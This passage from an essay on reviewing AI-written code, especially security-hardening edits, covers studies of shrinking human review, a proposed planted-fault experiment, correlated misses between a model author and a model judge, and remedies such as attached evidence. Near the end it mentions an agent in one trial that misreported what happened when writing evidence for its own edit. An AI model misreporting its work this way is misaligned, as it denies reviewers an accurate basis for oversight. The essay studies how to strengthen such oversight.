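*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the study period, active developers were each opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

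| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the shares and the total start from roughly the same months, the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold, and the number with no written human comment grew about fourfold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

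The records can't establish what caused the increase in silent approvals, though it looks like complacency. Each reviewer had about twice the workload, and an AI reviewer had already examined most of the changes. Lack of time and automation bias would both produce more silent approvals. A reviewer may also approve a change silently after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

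A steady revert rate is even less informative for hardening changes. Developers revert changes that cause trouble, and an overly loose policy, such as the file converter's filter, rarely causes any. The revert rate could therefore stay flat or even fall while reviewers accepted more overly loose policies.

The company is also an unusually favourable case because it has unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and the study covers all kinds of code. Still, the study shows that a large organisation can let automated review displace human review within a year without any warning from its ordinary quality measures.

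### Measuring the faults that reviewers catch

To measure how many faults reviewers catch, researchers have to know which edits are faulty. That requires planting them.

A suitable experiment would give experienced reviewers a set of hardening edits that had all passed their acceptance checks. Most would be sound, but the rest would each contain one fault of a known type, such as a filter that allows `execve` unnecessarily or an annotation that treats a byte count as an element count. The researchers would confirm each fault beforehand by running the code. They would randomly vary whether a reviewer had 10 or 50 edits to read in two hours, whether the edits were labeled as written by a person or an AI, and whether the check results were visible. Hiding the results would help separate automation bias from the other causes of missed faults.

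The main result would be the share of planted faults that reviewers caught. The experiment should also measure the share of sound edits they rejected, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. It is hard to choose how many faults to plant. Reviewers will soon become suspicious if half the edits are faulty, but if only 5% are, a person who reviews ten edits will usually see no faults, so the experiment would need a large number of people.

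Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject one proposed revision, which was either correct or incorrect. They also varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either alone or in combination with complexity.

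This does not support the idea that reviewers automatically trust or distrust an AI label. It also suggests the complexity of a hardening edit may matter more than who wrote it. But the experiment did not vary how many changes each person had to review, and its revisions were not specifically hardening edits, so it provides little evidence about the 50% and 80% figures in the illustration.

Rahman and colleagues describe earlier, smaller experiments with labels, which gave mixed results. In a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written, though the machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. In a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, telling participants that a language model had written some code changed how they checked and repaired it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026)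 adds that those participants searched and verified more, but also had a higher mental workload. The study used only 28 students and short code fragments, so the finding may not hold for someone reviewing a queue of 50 pull requests. If every change in that queue has the same AI label, the reviewer also can't use the label to decide which one deserves extra attention.

### A second model as reviewer

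A model can read every edit in a large set without tiring, including those no person has time to read. If its instructions and tools allow, it can also open the calling file or search for other routes to a dangerous operation. CodeMender's judge is one such reviewer. A model reviewer's value depends on whether it catches errors that the author and the human reviewer miss.

Suppose a person and a model each miss 20% of wrong edits. The probability that both miss the same one is

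0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16*r*

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated (*r* = 0), then of 50 wrong edits, two get past both reviewers. If *r* is 0.5, six do. If they always miss the same ones (*r* = 1), ten do, and the second reviewer has added nothing.

A model that reviews security edits may well make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. If both were trained on similar code, both may wrongly treat a parameter named `size` as a count of elements. Models with different training can also share an error when they share context. For example, if the writing model incorrectly describes a system-call filter as containing only the calls the program needs, a reviewing model that relies on that description starts from the same false premise.

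A judge's accuracy in finding other people's mistakes is a poor guide to its accuracy in finding its own. Sarker and Lahiri, for example, tested their model-only comparison on faults they had introduced themselves. In the 1Password study, the models graded patches they had written and missed most copies of an off-by-one error. The flawed reference fix may have contributed to this as much as shared training did.

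*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how much AI reviewers overlap in scientific peer review. For the study, 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts the human panel had commented on, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms.

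The AI reviews were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. This suggests that adding a model to a human reviewer brings in new findings, while adding a second model to the first brings in fewer. The comparison with code is loose, and two reviewers may make the same criticism because it is right, so overlap does not necessarily mean shared error. A direct test for hardening edits would collect the mistakes that one model makes and measure how many a second copy, and a model from another company, can find.

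The information given to the judge also matters. Siddiq and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only the title and description of agents' security pull requests and asked whether maintainers would merge them. It identified 18% of those that maintainers had rejected. The model is old, and a rejected change is not necessarily faulty, but the result is a reason not to have a judge rely mainly on the author's summary. It is better to give the judge the security requirement and the surrounding code, withhold the author's explanation, and ask for something that can be run, such as a request that the policy should refuse but allows. Reviewers can then check the judge's answer by running a test, without having to trust the model.

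### Small batches, named owners and attached evidence

Researchers have tested smaller changes more than the other two remedies. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment, concluded that splitting a change into separate, coherent parts supports the reviewer, but easier review does not necessarily mean that people find more faults. The complexity result from Singh and colleagues supports smaller changes more directly because it concerns the acceptance of wrong revisions, though they did not test splitting.

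Hardening changes are best split by protection, with one pull request for the disk encryption and another for the flow log. A reviewer can then check each pull request against a single security intent. Splitting doesn't reduce the total work, and it can separate edits that only make sense together. In Rego, one pull request might add a `deny` rule and another might add the line that makes `allow` depend on it. A reviewer who saw only the first could approve a rule that blocks nothing.

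A named owner is a person who answers for a change after the merge. Some projects already ask for something similar. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes disclosing AI use from answering for the change. Disclosure lets a reviewer know that a model wrote the image converter's filter. If the change has an owner, the reviewer can ask that person why the converter needs `socket`, and the owner can tighten the filter later. The study's figures show how common such rules are, but not that reviewers catch more faults when a change has an owner.

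Attaching evidence to an edit addresses the original problem most directly, because it gives the reviewer the facts that the diff leaves out. For the converter, the evidence could be a list of the permissions the program still ran without; for the flow log, the entry for a rejected connection; and for the table of integers, the results of the two tests on either side of the limit.

The experimental support for this is promising but limited. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 practitioners and students used a tool that showed how a change affected the rest of the program. They found more bugs while reviewing quickly. Maintainers do not always favor changes that come with more evidence, though. In the data from Rabbi and colleagues, security changes with test code had about half the odds of being merged, after adjustment for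 other factors, and took longer to review. The tests may have been poor, or they may have given reviewers more to question.

When the model that made an edit also writes the evidence for it, the model can repeat its original error or misreport what happened, as the agent in Byrnes and Dodds' trial did. The project's own systems should therefore run the tests and attach the raw results. The reviewer still has to decide whether the tests cover the right danger, but that is a much smaller question than whether 30 system calls are all necessary, and a person may be able to answer it in three minutes.
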